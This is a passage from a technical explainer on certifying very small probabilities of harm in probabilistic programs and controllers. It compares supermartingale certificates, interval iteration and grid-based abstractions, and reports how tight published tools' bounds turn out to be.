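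Adding up the cases is also practical here, but only because the walk has just 66 positions between its two ends. A verifier can store the probability of each position and update them all at each step. After about 330 steps, the probability of harm found so far plus the probability still unresolved falls below one in a million, and another hundred steps make the unresolved part negligible. A laptop can do the whole calculation in an instant.

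### Searching for a certificate

A perfect certificate always exists. It is V(s), the true probability of harm starting from state s, which is never negative, equals 1 at harm, and has an average over the next step equal to its current value. Takisaka and colleagues proved the corresponding result for programs with nondeterminism, where the perfect certificate gives the exact worst-case probability. So when a certificate gives a poor bound, there is a better one that the search did not find.

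But finding the perfect certificate means solving the whole problem for every state at once. For a power grid, the certificate could be as complicated as the grid. Verifiers therefore search within a *template*, a formula with a few unknown coefficients. If the template is a straight line, a standard optimisation program can find the best coefficients quickly, but it can't produce the exponential certificate for the walk. Polynomials take more work, and neural networks take more still.

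*Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents methods for finding exponential certificates, because the probability of a rare failure often falls exponentially with the distance from the failure. One method finds the best exponential by convex optimisation, for programs whose steps are simple enough. A faster method finds a linear score that drifts away from harm, then turns it into an exponential certificate with Hoeffding's lemma, a general inequality that uses only the average drift and the range of possible steps.

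For the walk, the faster method gives the valid certificate V(x) = e^(0.8(x − 17)), which proves an upper bound of 1.24 × 10⁻⁶. The walk's actual risk is below one in a million, but the verifier would reject it because the proven bound is above that limit. An older method based on Azuma's inequality gives at best half the exponent, so the lowest bound it can prove is about one in a thousand.

The next table gives the tightness of each bound as the harmful position h moves further away. The walk and its safe stop stay the same.

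| Certificate | h = 3 (true probability 0.079) | h = 17 (5.6 × 10⁻⁷) | h = 34 (3.1 × 10⁻¹³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best exponential, (7/3)^(x − h) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hoeffding, e^(0.8(x − h)) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Rounded base, 2^(x − h) | 1.6 | 14 | 190 |
| Azuma at best, e^(0.4(x − h)) | 3.8 | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Best straight line | 12 | 1.3 million | 1.9 trillion |

Most of these methods might seem decent at h = 3, but an exponential with a slightly wrong base loses a fixed factor at every position, and these factors multiply over longer distances. The straight line barely changes while the true probability falls sharply. Testing a template on events with a probability of a few per cent therefore reveals little about how it will perform at one in a million.

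An exponential template doesn't suit every problem either. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a tortoise with a 40-step lead in a 100-step race moves one step per round, and a hare jumps two steps with probability one half. The best exponential certificate gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the hare's chance of winning. The true chance, which a binomial sum gives directly, is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is about six times the true chance, which is close enough for most purposes, but getting it required a template that suited the problem.

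Relaxing the requirement that V must not rise at any single step can also improve the bounds, and it lets simpler templates qualify. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) treats this requirement as needlessly strict and combines ways of loosening it that keep the bound sound.

### Rounding to the worst case

A verifier that groups states into regions has to treat the system as always being at the worst point of its region, which can make the bound useless. For example, if it groups the walk's positions into neighbouring pairs, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the worse position in each pair is the upper one. From there, the walk moves up into the next pair with probability 0.3, and the verifier places it at that pair's upper position. With probability 0.7 it moves down to the lower position of the same pair, and the verifier moves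 it back to the upper one. The rounded walk can never descend, so it is certain to reach +17 eventually, and the bound is 1 although the true risk is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The usual way to tighten the bound is to use smaller regions. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that certificates and region-based methods approximate the same calculation, which works backwards from harm to find the risk in every earlier state. It also proves that, for the systems studied, region-based bounds over a fixed number of steps converge to the true probability as the regions shrink. The number of regions needed is still a difficulty, especially in models with many variables.

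Certificates can also involve worst-case rounding. Many systems would fail eventually if they ran forever, so a V that never rises on average could prove nothing useful about them. The usual solution is to let V rise on average by up to β per step, which makes the bound over H steps V(start) + βH. But β has to cover the worst state in the safe region, and the formula adds β at every step, even when the system is in a harmless state. In a one-dimensional example with a true risk of 1.2%, Laurenti and Lahijanian found that raising the polynomial degree from 4 to 16 lowered the bound only from about 17% to 16%.

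At small thresholds, the allowance β is nearly zero. If the yearly limit is one in a million, β can be at most about 10⁻¹³ for a grid controller that makes 8 million decisions a year. One remedy is to include time in the state, so that V can depend on how many steps remain. Wang and colleagues do this with a step counter, which gives the verifier one more variable to handle.

Checking a certificate also becomes harder as the threshold falls. If the state is continuous, the checker can't test every point, so it tests a grid of points and adds a safety margin for the gaps. The margin grows with the steepness of V. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) scales the certificate V to be at most 1 at the start, so a threshold of one in a million requires V to reach at least 1,000,000 at harm. If harm is 17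 units away, the average slope is about 59,000 per unit. Lowering the threshold tenfold makes this slope ten times steeper, so the grid has to be correspondingly finer.

Badings and colleagues therefore train a neural network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, with an average slope of 0.8 per unit, and lowering the limit tenfold adds just 2.3 to the rise. The condition on the average is in principle harder to meet in this form, but in practice the gentler slope more than compensated, and they verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

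### Forgetting what goes together

Verifiers also lose information about how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a controller sets generation exactly equal to demand, and demand is between 900 and 1,000 megawatts. A verifier using interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each quantity, computes the same range for generation. It then subtracts one range from the other and gets a possible imbalance of up to 100 megawatts in either direction, although the true imbalance is always zero.

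Splitting demand into two 50-megawatt ranges is enough if the grid can tolerate an imbalance of 60 megawatts. If no imbalance is allowed, splitting doesn't help, because subtracting even the narrowest range from itself gives a range that includes numbers above zero. Beutner and colleagues guarantee convergence only for programs that avoid this problem, for example by using each random value at most once in any given test. A verifier that handled the formula symbolically would cancel the two quantities and get zero.

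Ignoring independence between events can loosen a bound just as much. The four lines from the importance-sampling example fail independently, so the probability that all four fail on the same evening is only one in 100 million. A verifier that analyses each line separately and keeps only the four probabilities must allow for the lines always failing together. The lowest sound bound it can give is then 0.01, which is a million times too high. With two lines the bound would be a hundred times too high, and with one line it would be exact. Catastrophes in well-designed systems usually require several things to go wrong at once, so the rarer the catastrophe, the more information the verifier has to keep about how the failures are related.

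## How tight are the bounds that published tools have achieved?

Tools have certified bounds far below one in a million, but only for programs with a few variables. Where the true probability is easy to calculate separately, the best of these bounds are about 5 to 50 times too high. Most other published bounds concern much more likely events, and their errors are much larger than one in a million.

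### Tiny bounds for simple programs

The smallest bounds come from Wang and colleagues, who tested their exponential certificates on nine programs with three settings each. Of the 27 upper bounds from their best method, 22 are below one in a million, and none took more than 1.72 seconds to compute. The lowest, for a random walk in three dimensions, is 10⁻³²³⁰.

Wang and colleagues compared these bounds with earlier bounds, not with true probabilities. The earlier bound for the three-dimensional walk, 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, was already below one in a million, and the new one is thousands of orders of magnitude lower. Measuring how tight the bounds are requires the true probabilities, which are easy to calculate for two of the programs.

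One example is the race between the tortoise and the hare. When the tortoise has a 35-step lead, the hare's true chance of winning is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound is 6.1 times that. With a 40-step lead, the bound is about six times the true chance. With a 45-step lead, the true chance is 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ and the bound is 4.5 times that. In this example, the bound gets slightly tighter as the event gets rarer.

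The other is a walk that starts at 0, moves up with probability 3/4 or down with probability 1/4, and stops when it reaches 100. It takes 200 steps on average, and harm means taking more than some permitted number of steps. The next table gives the true probability of harm and three certified bounds on it, each with its tightness in brackets.

| Steps permitted | True probability | Best exponential | Earlier method | Hoeffding method |
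|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ (22) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ (340) | 1.9 × 10⁻³ (200,000) |
| 500 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² (35) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ (3,100) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (320 million) |
| 600 | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ (48) | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ (27,000) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ (550 billion) |

From the first row to the last, the true probability falls by a factor of about 100 billion, while the tightness of the best exponential only goes from 22 to 48. An engineer could make up for that with a slightly larger safety margin. In the first row, the walk's true risk is a hundred times below the one-in-a-million limit, but the walk passes the test only if the best exponential is used instead of the earlier method.

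The Hoeffding method has the better theoretical guarantee on running time, but it took about 50 seconds to compute each of these bounds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the best exponential.

Sampling could not have produced these bounds, because proving the 500-step bound at 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule would take 1.9 trillion runs without a failure. But calculating the probability directly would have worked just as well as a certificate. The walk can reach at most 600 positions in 500 steps, so a program can find the exact probability with fewer than 300,000 small sums.

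All nine programs have features that make them easier to bound. Their variables change only by linear formulas, and every run starts from the same known values. The method also excludes nondeterminism, so an operator's choices would have to be assigned probabilities. Wang and colleagues worked out the limits on each program's variables by hand, although other tools can automate this step. In the two programs whose risks are calculated above, each step tends to move the system away from harm.

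### Following the loop for longer

Diabolo, the tool of Zaiser and colleagues, has also produced a bound below one in a million. For a model of a protocol that resends lost messages, it took 0.6 seconds to compute an upper bound of 1.49 × 10⁻⁹ on the expected value of one of the program's variables. This is about three times the true value of 4.99 × 10⁻¹⁰. The variable can only be a whole number from zero upwards, so the probability that it isn't zero is at most its expected value, and therefore at most about 1.5 in a billion.

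The simpler of Diabolo's two methods is the adding-up method from the previous section. In the die puzzle, following two throws gave a useless bound of 5/4. Diabolo followed 40 throws in five thousandths of a second, which left 3⁻⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, of the probability unresolved. The bound on any probability in the puzzle is then off by less than 10⁻¹⁸. For example, the chance that the player needs more than 20 throws, given that all are even, is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound on it would be correct to about eight digits.

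The other method fits a geometric tail to the unresolved cases, so the bound keeps falling after the tool stops following the loop. It found a bound for 37 of 43 test programs. For five of the other six, no bound of this shape exists.

Diabolo does less well when a loop takes long to finish. On a one-dimensional random walk whose expected value is 2, it gave an upper bound of 2.54. On a two-dimensional walk the lower and upper bounds were 7.4 and 100, and on a three-dimensional one they were 9.4 and 685,000, after nearly five minutes of computing. It was also tested on a protocol in which computers on a ring pass tokens around until only one token is left. Bounding the expected value took 1.7 seconds for three computers and two minutes for four. With five, Diabolo reached its five-minute time limit.

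A bound can be loose when the tool doesn't represent how variables are related. For one small program whose result is always zero, Diabolo's upper bound on the expected value is 0.007. A geometric tail can't capture the fact that two variables grow together, so the bound also covers combinations of values that never occur. If a nonzero result meant harm, the program's certified risk bound would be 0.7%, even though the program is perfectly safe.

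### Likely events, read the other way round

Most tools for probabilistic programs have been tried on events more likely than one in a million. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani, 2013) describes a tool that analyses some of the paths a program can take and counts the rest as harmful. The tool can therefore prove a bound of one in a million only if the analysed paths cover at least 99.9999% of the probability.

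Beutner and colleagues compared this tool with their own, GuBPI, on 18 queries. On a query about a cart, the older tool gave an upper bound of 11.5% in 0.15 seconds, and GuBPI gave 0.01% in 67 seconds. On another, the older tool's upper bound on a probability was 3.1, and GuBPI's was 0.97. Many of GuBPI's intervals are narrow, such as 0.6134 to 0.6135, but an additive error of 0.0001 is still a hundred times too large for a one-in-a-million test.

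*Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) uses *polynomial solving*, which looks for polynomials that stay above or below the wanted quantity from every starting point, instead of following the loop round by round. On most of its test queries the event is almost certain, and a lower bound that looks tight can still give a loose upper bound on the probability that the event does not happen. In one case the tool proves a probability of at least 0.9940, where a simulation gives 0.9991. If harm means the event does *not* happen, the upper bound on harm is 0.006, about seven times the simulated value of 0.0009.

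Read this way, the polynomial bound for one query about a random walk is roughly 200 times too high, and GuBPI's is over 500 times too high. GuBPI also gave the same lower bound, 0.7381, for two queries about another program, which implies that the event fails to happen at most 26% of the time. In the simulation, it failed to happen 0.62% of the time for the first query and 0.07% for the second, about a ninefold difference. GuBPI's bound is the same for both because most of the 26% comes from cases it left unresolved.

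The next table compares some of the main results. Where the published result is a lower bound on the probability of a likely event, the table shows the corresponding upper bound on the probability that the event does not happen.

| System | Method | Horizon | Certified bound | True or simulated value | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise and hare, 2 variables | Best exponential | 60 rounds | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.8 | 0.9 s |
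| Unfinished walk, 2 variables | Best exponential | 600 steps | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 48 | 0.7 s |
| Message protocol (expected value) | Diabolo, geometric tail | Whole run | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 0.6 s |
| Result that is always zero (expected value) | Diabolo, geometric tail | Whole run | 0.007 | 0 | Infinite | 2.4 s |
| Walk with growing steps | Polynomial | Whole run | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 1.0 | 7 s |
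| Sum of random numbers | Polynomial | Whole run | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 7 | 9 s |
| Walk with random step lengths | Polynomial | Whole run | 0.020 | 0.0001 | About 200 | 26 s |
| The same walk | GuBPI | Whole run | 0.054 | 0.0001 | Over 500 | 174 s |

The last two ratios are rough because the published simulation results have only four decimal places.

Some of the error in a polynomial bound depends on the user's settings. In one worked example, the tool replaces a bell curve with polynomials that are within 0.00001 of it, which adds 0.00003 to the bound. A user would need a much closer fit to certify a risk below one in a million. In the same example, the error from ignoring very large values of the variables is only about 2 × 10⁻³³⁰, so one loose step can account for most of the error even when every other step is nearly exact.

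### Finite models and the stopping problem

A world model with finitely many states and a known probability for each move between them is a finite Markov model. Programs called model checkers compute the probability of harm from every state of such a model, usually by *value iteration*. The checker gives each harmful state the value 1 and every other state 0. In each round, it replaces the value of every harmless state with the average value after the next step. Where the model has a choice without probabilities, the checker uses the worst option. After n rounds, each value is the probability of harm within n steps.

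These values rise towards the true probability, so they are too low at every stage. The checker usually stops when a round changes them very little, which can be far too early. Suppose that each second, a hidden fault in a grid controller has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a blackout and a nine-in-ten-million chance of being repaired. Otherwise the fault remains. One fault in ten will eventually cause a blackout. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to one in ten million. A checker set to stop when the change is below one in a million would stop there and report a risk that is a million times too low.

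PRISM, a widely used model checker, stops by default when the relative change between rounds is below one part in a million. That is better, but in this example it stops after about 693,000 rounds with an answer of 5%, half the true value. Because the fault lasts for a long time, each round changes the answer so little that PRISM stops before the answer has converged.

*Interval iteration* corrects this by adding a second sequence that approaches the true probability from above. The checker first finds the states from which harm is impossible and fixes their value at 0. It starts every other state in the second sequence at 1, then updates both sequences in the same way. The lower values rise, the upper values fall, and the true probability is always between them. In the example, the interval after 693,000 rounds is from 5% to 55%, which is wide enough to show that the computation has not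 converged. After 6.9 million rounds, the upper value is within 1% of the true probability.

The upper values also meet the three conditions for a supermartingale certificate at every stage, so the checker can stop once the upper value is low enough and output the list of values. Someone else can then confirm the bound with a single pass through the model.

When a model includes choices, the upper values may not converge. If a human operator can wait as long as they like and waiting changes nothing, an upper value of 1 can stay at 1 forever, because waiting always appears to be the worst option. The checker must first find the groups of states in which the operator could stay forever and merge each group into a single state. Waiting forever then counts as harmless, and the upper values converge.

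Rare events are not especially difficult for this method. The number of rounds depends mainly on how long the system takes to settle, and the checker can continue until the upper and lower values differ by only, say, one part in a million. For the 66-position walk in the previous section, a few hundred rounds were enough to bound a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits even for very small numbers, though a strictly sound checker has to round the upper values up.

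However, the checker needs to compute the probability of harm rather than of safety, because the same arithmetic can't distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by much less than 10⁻¹⁶. It rounds a safety probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1. Russell's limit for extinction came to 10⁻¹⁷ per action at a billion actions a year, so a tool that reported the probability of safety would report 1 both for a system at that limit and for one that never fails.

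Exact methods do even better when the model suits them. In the example of the hidden fault, solving one linear equation gives the exact answer, 10%. Beutner and colleagues point to Dice, a system that computes exact probabilities for programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables by splitting each program into nearly independent parts. A verifier can therefore handle many variables if most of them have little to do with each other. However, Dice requires discrete variables and doesn't support unbounded loops.

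### Neural certificates for controllers

A controller usually deals with continuous quantities, such as speeds and angles, and published bounds for such systems are often much looser. Even in Laurenti and Lahijanian's one-dimensional example, the best polynomial certificate gave a bound that was 13 times too high.

The main exception is the work of Badings and colleagues, who used logarithmic certificates to verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999% for a system with continuous variables and a neural network as its controller. Success means that the system reaches its goal without ever entering a dangerous region. The remaining one in a million covers both entering a dangerous region and failing to reach the goal, so the probability of danger alone is certified to be at most one in a million.

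The tightness of this bound is unknown. The user chooses the threshold and the method searches for a certificate that meets it, so a success at 99.9999% doesn't show whether the real risk is just under one in a million or a thousand times lower. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much harder it will be to certify a risk ten times lower.

Some researchers check a neural certificate by giving the network to a general logic solver. Others split the state space into regions and keep subdividing those they can't yet verify. Badings and colleagues use a grid of points with a safety margin, as described earlier. Each added state variable multiplies the number of grid points, so their approach suits systems with only a few variables.

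### When sound bounds contradict each other

Even when a method for computing bounds is sound, the program that implements it can return wrong ones. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with the 2013 tool on 18 queries and marked the two tools' intervals as contradictory on three. The published intervals for a fourth query don't overlap either. One runs from 0.6633 to 0.7234 and the other from 0.7417 to 0.7418. In the largest disagreement, over a medical formula, one tool gave a probability between 55% and 56% and the other between 0.03% and 0.04%. Beutner and colleagues checked the contradictions they had marked by running a simulation with a million samples, and the results agreed with GuBPI.

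Comparing the polynomial tool with GuBPI then revealed a fault in GuBPI too. For one program, GuBPI bounded a probability between 0.58 and 0.64, but a simulation gave 0.91. GuBPI had apparently missed some of the program's possible runs, and its developers fixed the error. The polynomial tool's solver also made numerical errors, which sometimes produced upper bounds below zero on quantities that can't be negative.

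A similar slip seems to affect one result from Wang and colleagues. They consider a random walk on a computer that has a one-in-ten-million chance of failing at each step. The walk takes 198 steps on average, so the chance of a failure before it finishes is about 1.98 × 10⁻⁵. Their worked example gives a bound almost equal to this, but their table of results implies a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the true value. The run in the table probably used different settings from the printed program.

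Simulation exposed the faults in the two tools because the probabilities were large, but it would be much less help with small ones. If a tool reported one in 100 million when the true probability was one in a million, a simulation with a million runs would show no failures 37% of the time. For a bound such as 1.6 × 10⁻¹², no simulation of a practical size could reveal even a large error.

A separate checker is a better safeguard. Diabolo uses a fast numerical solver that makes rounding errors, so it tightens the conditions slightly before solving them and then checks the solution in exact fractions. A solver error can then leave the user without a bound, but it can't produce a false one. The check doesn't catch mistakes in translating the program into conditions, such as overlooking some of the program's runs.

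### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all the test programs are short enough to print on a page. Many are textbook puzzles or random walks, and Zaiser and colleagues wrote 14 of their 43 themselves. They also left out 15 programs from other collections because these depended on continuous distributions, which Diabolo can't handle. GuBPI could not process some of the 2013 tool's test programs because they had many conditions and therefore too many possible paths. A tool's success rate on these programs is therefore a poor guide to how often it would work on a new system.

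Tightness is also easiest to measure on problems that don't need a certificate, because a short calculation or a simulation can supply the true value. The ratios above were all computed this way. For a large model with a risk of one in a million, often neither method would be available, so a user would see only the bound and could not tell how tight it was.

Few of the benchmarks were built around rare events. Wang and colleagues mostly obtained small probabilities by raising the limit in an ordinary program, for example from 400 steps to 600. Harm in these programs comes from a long run of bad luck in one direction, which suits an exponential certificate very well. But a catastrophe in a power grid could also come from a single sudden event.

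For example, suppose that the walk from the previous section, with its safe stop at −50 and harm at +17, also has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of jumping straight to +17. The walk lasts about 125 steps, so the jump adds only 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk, and the total is 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, still below one in a million. But the best exponential certificate now gives a bound of 0.9%, about 14,000 times the true risk. Its value has to be large enough everywhere to account for the possible jump, even at −49, where the original certificate was almost zero. This requires a much flatter exponential, which has a higher value at the start.

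Someone who knows about the jump can easily fix this by adding a straight line with a tiny slope to the original exponential, which gives a valid certificate with a bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. An automatic search would find this certificate only if its template allowed such a sum. A tool tested only on systems that go wrong through accumulated bad luck could have an excellent record and still fail on a system that can also go wrong in one other, very unlikely way.

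## Why do bounds worsen with more dimensions and longer horizons?

Interval iteration needs a finite list of states, and a power grid doesn't have one, because its frequency, line loads and battery charges vary continuously. A verifier can divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables (the *dimension* of the model), and a longer horizon requires narrower cells.

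### From a continuous model to a grid

*FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a tool that builds such a grid automatically. The tool picks one representative point in each cell and computes the probability of moving from that point into every other cell. This gives a finite Markov model that a model checker can solve. The answer is slightly wrong because the model treats the system as being at the representative point when it can be anywhere in the cell.

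To bound the error, let t(s′|s) be the probability density of the next state s′ when the current state is s. The smoothness constant h limits how fast this density can change as s moves:

|t(s′|s) − t(s′|z)| ≤ h × distance between s and z

If a cell has width w, replacing s with the representative point z changes the density by at most hw at every s′. The verifier uses the density to average the later probabilities of harm, which all lie between 0 and 1. Over a state space of volume L, the average therefore changes by at most hwL. At the next step back in time the verifier averages numbers that are already slightly wrong. Averaging can't enlarge their error, so each step only adds another hwL. After T steps:

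error ≤ T × h × w × L

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula for a wide range of specifications. The verifier adds the error to the computed probability to get a sound upper bound.

Suppose the limit is one in a million and the verifier can allow an error of 10⁻⁷. With 100 steps, a smoothness constant of 1 and a volume of 1, the cells must be 10⁻⁹ wide. A computer can handle the billion cells this requires for one variable, but three variables require 10²⁷. At one byte per cell, these would fill a million billion one-terabyte disks, not counting the probabilities of moving between cells. Doubling the horizon halves the permitted width, which doubles the number of cells for one variable and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten.

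An error of 1% would require cells 10⁻⁴ wide, which means 10¹² cells in three dimensions. Small thresholds need so many cells because the formula gives an additive error, and each tenfold reduction in that error multiplies the number of cells by ten for each variable.

The smoothness constant is also often far above 1. If a variable keeps its value from one step to the next apart from normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the constant is about 0.24/σ², or 2,400 when σ is 0.01. When the noise is small, the density is a tall, narrow spike, so even a tiny change in the starting point can greatly change the density at a given point. A precisely built machine therefore gets a worse bound than a less precise one, and Lavaei and colleagues point out that the error bound goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero. For systems with little noise, a verifier can instead bound how far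 the simplified model's path strays from the real one, but this works only if neighbouring paths in the system draw closer together.

### Finer cells only where they matter

FAUST² can start with a coarse grid and split only the cells with the largest errors, using a separate smoothness constant for each pair of cells. This helps if the density changes quickly only in a small part of the state space. If only a thousandth of the volume needs the narrowest cells, the three-variable example needs about 10²⁴ cells instead of 10²⁷.

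Measuring the error as a factor helps more. If the density changes by a factor of at most 1 + ε across any cell, the probability of harm is wrong by at most that factor after one step, and by at most (1 + ε)^T after T steps. To keep the overshoot below 10% over 100 steps, ε must be about 0.001, however unlikely the harm is. For a variable between 0 and 1 with a noise level σ of 0.2, this takes about 26,000 cells, whereas the additive formula needs 6 billion for an error of 10⁻⁷. With three such variables, the factor method still needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ cells.

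A finite factor may not exist if the noise has a hard limit, because a jump can then be possible from one end of a cell and impossible from the other. Badings and colleagues apply the same idea of using factors in their logarithmic certificates, since a logarithm turns factors into differences.

### Ranges in place of a separate error

In an *interval Markov decision process*, each move from one cell to another has a range of probabilities that covers every starting point in the first cell. The verifier computes the bound using the worst values in these ranges. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) explains that this gives a tighter bound than calculating an error separately and adding it at the end, because uncertainty about a cell affects the result only as much as that cell matters to the result.

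*StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019) compared both approaches on a model of the carbon dioxide level and temperature of a room over three steps. With 576 cells, the smoothness formula gave an error of at least 1, which is useless for a probability, and the interval method gave 0.236. With 4,225 cells, the errors were 0.900 and 0.089. Halving the width of the cells roughly halved the interval method's error. If that continued, even this problem with two variables and three steps would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ cells to reach an error of 10⁻⁷.

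Intervals also lose some information. In an example from Gracia and Lahijanian, one fifth of the possible disturbances always push the system from region 1 into region 5 or region 6. None is certain to lead to either particular region, so the lower limit on each region's probability is zero. The interval model therefore allows both probabilities to be zero at once, which can't happen in the real system. Their alternative assigns a probability of one fifth to the pair and assumes the worst case for which of the two regions the system enters. They prove that this gives tighter bounds than intervals on the same grid, but it doesn't reduce the number of cells in a grid of a given width.

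Cauchi and colleagues also ran the interval method on models with 2 to 12 variables. With 12 variables, it used only 8,190 states, took just under six hours and had an error of 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. They credit the small error partly to the dynamics, which pull each variable towards zero. But it is no evidence that the tool could bound a rare failure in 12 dimensions, because failure in this model is certain. The specification was that every variable stay between −1 and 1 forever, and the probability of that is exactly zero because the normally distributed noise will eventually push the system out of this range. The tool therefore had to show only that failure is almost certain. Even with such coarse cells, the number of states doubled with each added variable.

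### Using the structure of the system

In many large systems, each variable depends directly on only a few others. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) uses this to store a small table for each variable instead of one huge table for the whole system. The paper tests the idea on a chain of variables, each influenced only by itself and the one before it, with independent noise. The horizon is 10 steps and the permitted error is 0.2. The next table gives the size of the calculation as the number of variables increases.

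| Variables | Operations, uniform grid | Operations, structured method | Table entries, structured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹² | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 9.5 × 10¹²⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹³ |

The structured method needs far less storage and computing time, and its storage hardly grows after the first few variables. Its computing time still grows exponentially because the risk depends on all the variables together, and the verifier must compute it for every combination. The permitted error of 0.2 is also two million times larger than 10⁻⁷. Reducing the error to 10⁻⁷ by making the cells two million times narrower would increase the storage for four variables from 1.8 × 10¹² entries to about 10³¹.

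Tensor decompositions shrink the table of risks too. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (Wang, Sun and Haesaert, 2025) writes the risk as a sum of products, where each factor depends on a single variable. With six variables and 1,000 cells for each, the full table has 10¹⁸ entries, while one product needs only 6,000 numbers and a hundred products need 600,000. The method assumes decoupled dynamics, where no variable's next value depends on the others. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption in a version for continuous linear systems. The assumption suits a group of robots that each move independently, but not a power grid, where a failed line shifts its load onto its neighbours.

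Progress has been steady but modest in scale. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) combines structure with intervals and builds the model from noisy observations of the system. Its method needed up to 23 times less memory than a leading unstructured method and raised the certified probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The examples include a pendulum, a unicycle and a planar robot with four dimensions.

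A verifier that can use only a system's smoothness can't do much better than a uniform grid. *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming for Multistage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2019) proves this for a related optimisation problem. In d dimensions, an algorithm may be left with a wide gap between its upper and lower bounds if it samples fewer than (DL/2β)^d points, where D is the size of the region, L the smoothness constant and β the error allowed at each stage. If D and L are 1 and an error of 10⁻⁷ is spread over 100 stages, this threshold is 1.25 × 10²⁶ points in three dimensions, compared with 10²⁷ cells for the grid in the first example.

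Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, found a similar limit by treating a finite model as a compressed recording of the system's paths. The theory of data compression then gives a minimum model size for any given accuracy. For a system with n variables, making the average distance between real and recorded paths ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 10ⁿ, however the engineer arranges the cells. Their result covers systems without randomness and concerns average accuracy, so a coarser model might still be enough for one particular rare event.

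### Certificates still have to be checked everywhere

A supermartingale certificate is a formula or a neural network, so it can be stored without a grid. A polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients in three variables and 8,008 in ten, which is manageable. The checker can often confirm the polynomial's conditions by algebra. But low-degree polynomials fit small probabilities badly, as the random walk showed, and Gracia and Lahijanian describe certificates in general as more conservative than grid methods.

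A neural certificate can take more complicated shapes, but the checker then has to cover the whole state space with a grid. In the method of Badings and colleagues, the certificate's expected fall over the next step must exceed a safety margin in each cell. This margin is the cell's size multiplied by an overall steepness, which combines the steepness of the certificate, the system and the controller. Computing the exact steepness of a large neural network is impractical, so the checker uses an upper limit, which requires narrower cells than the exact value would.

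If the overall steepness is 10 and the certificate falls by 0.1 on average at every step, the size measure must be below 0.01. This measure adds up the distances along all the variables, so with more variables the cells also have to be narrower in each direction. Covering a unit cube takes about 10,000 cells for two variables, 1.6 billion for four and 6.6 × 10²⁰ for eight. The risk limit affects these numbers only through the steepness. Using logarithms largely removes that effect, but not the effect of the number of variables. Splitting only the cells that fail the check reduces the count, as it does for grids.

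Ammann hopes that ARIA's tools will eventually handle models with infinitely many dimensions, such as a model of the temperature at every point along a power line. A uniform grid can't cover such a model, so a verifier would need either an algebraic proof or a way to show that only a few dimensions matter.

### What happens as time passes

A planner can avoid the grid by exploring only the futures that start from the current state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a sampling method whose computation doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon. Computation also grows exponentially with the horizon for a verifier that follows every possible history.

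Most bounds grow far more slowly with time, and some of that growth reflects a real increase in risk. For example, a variable x starts at 0, and at each step it loses a fifth of its value and then gets normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.2. Harm means moving more than 2 away from 0. In the long run x has a standard deviation of 1/3, so harm is six standard deviations away. The probability of being in the harmful region at any given step is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. Summing this probability over the steps gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 steps and 1.6% for 8 million. These bounds are only about 5% too high, because the actual risk also accumulates.

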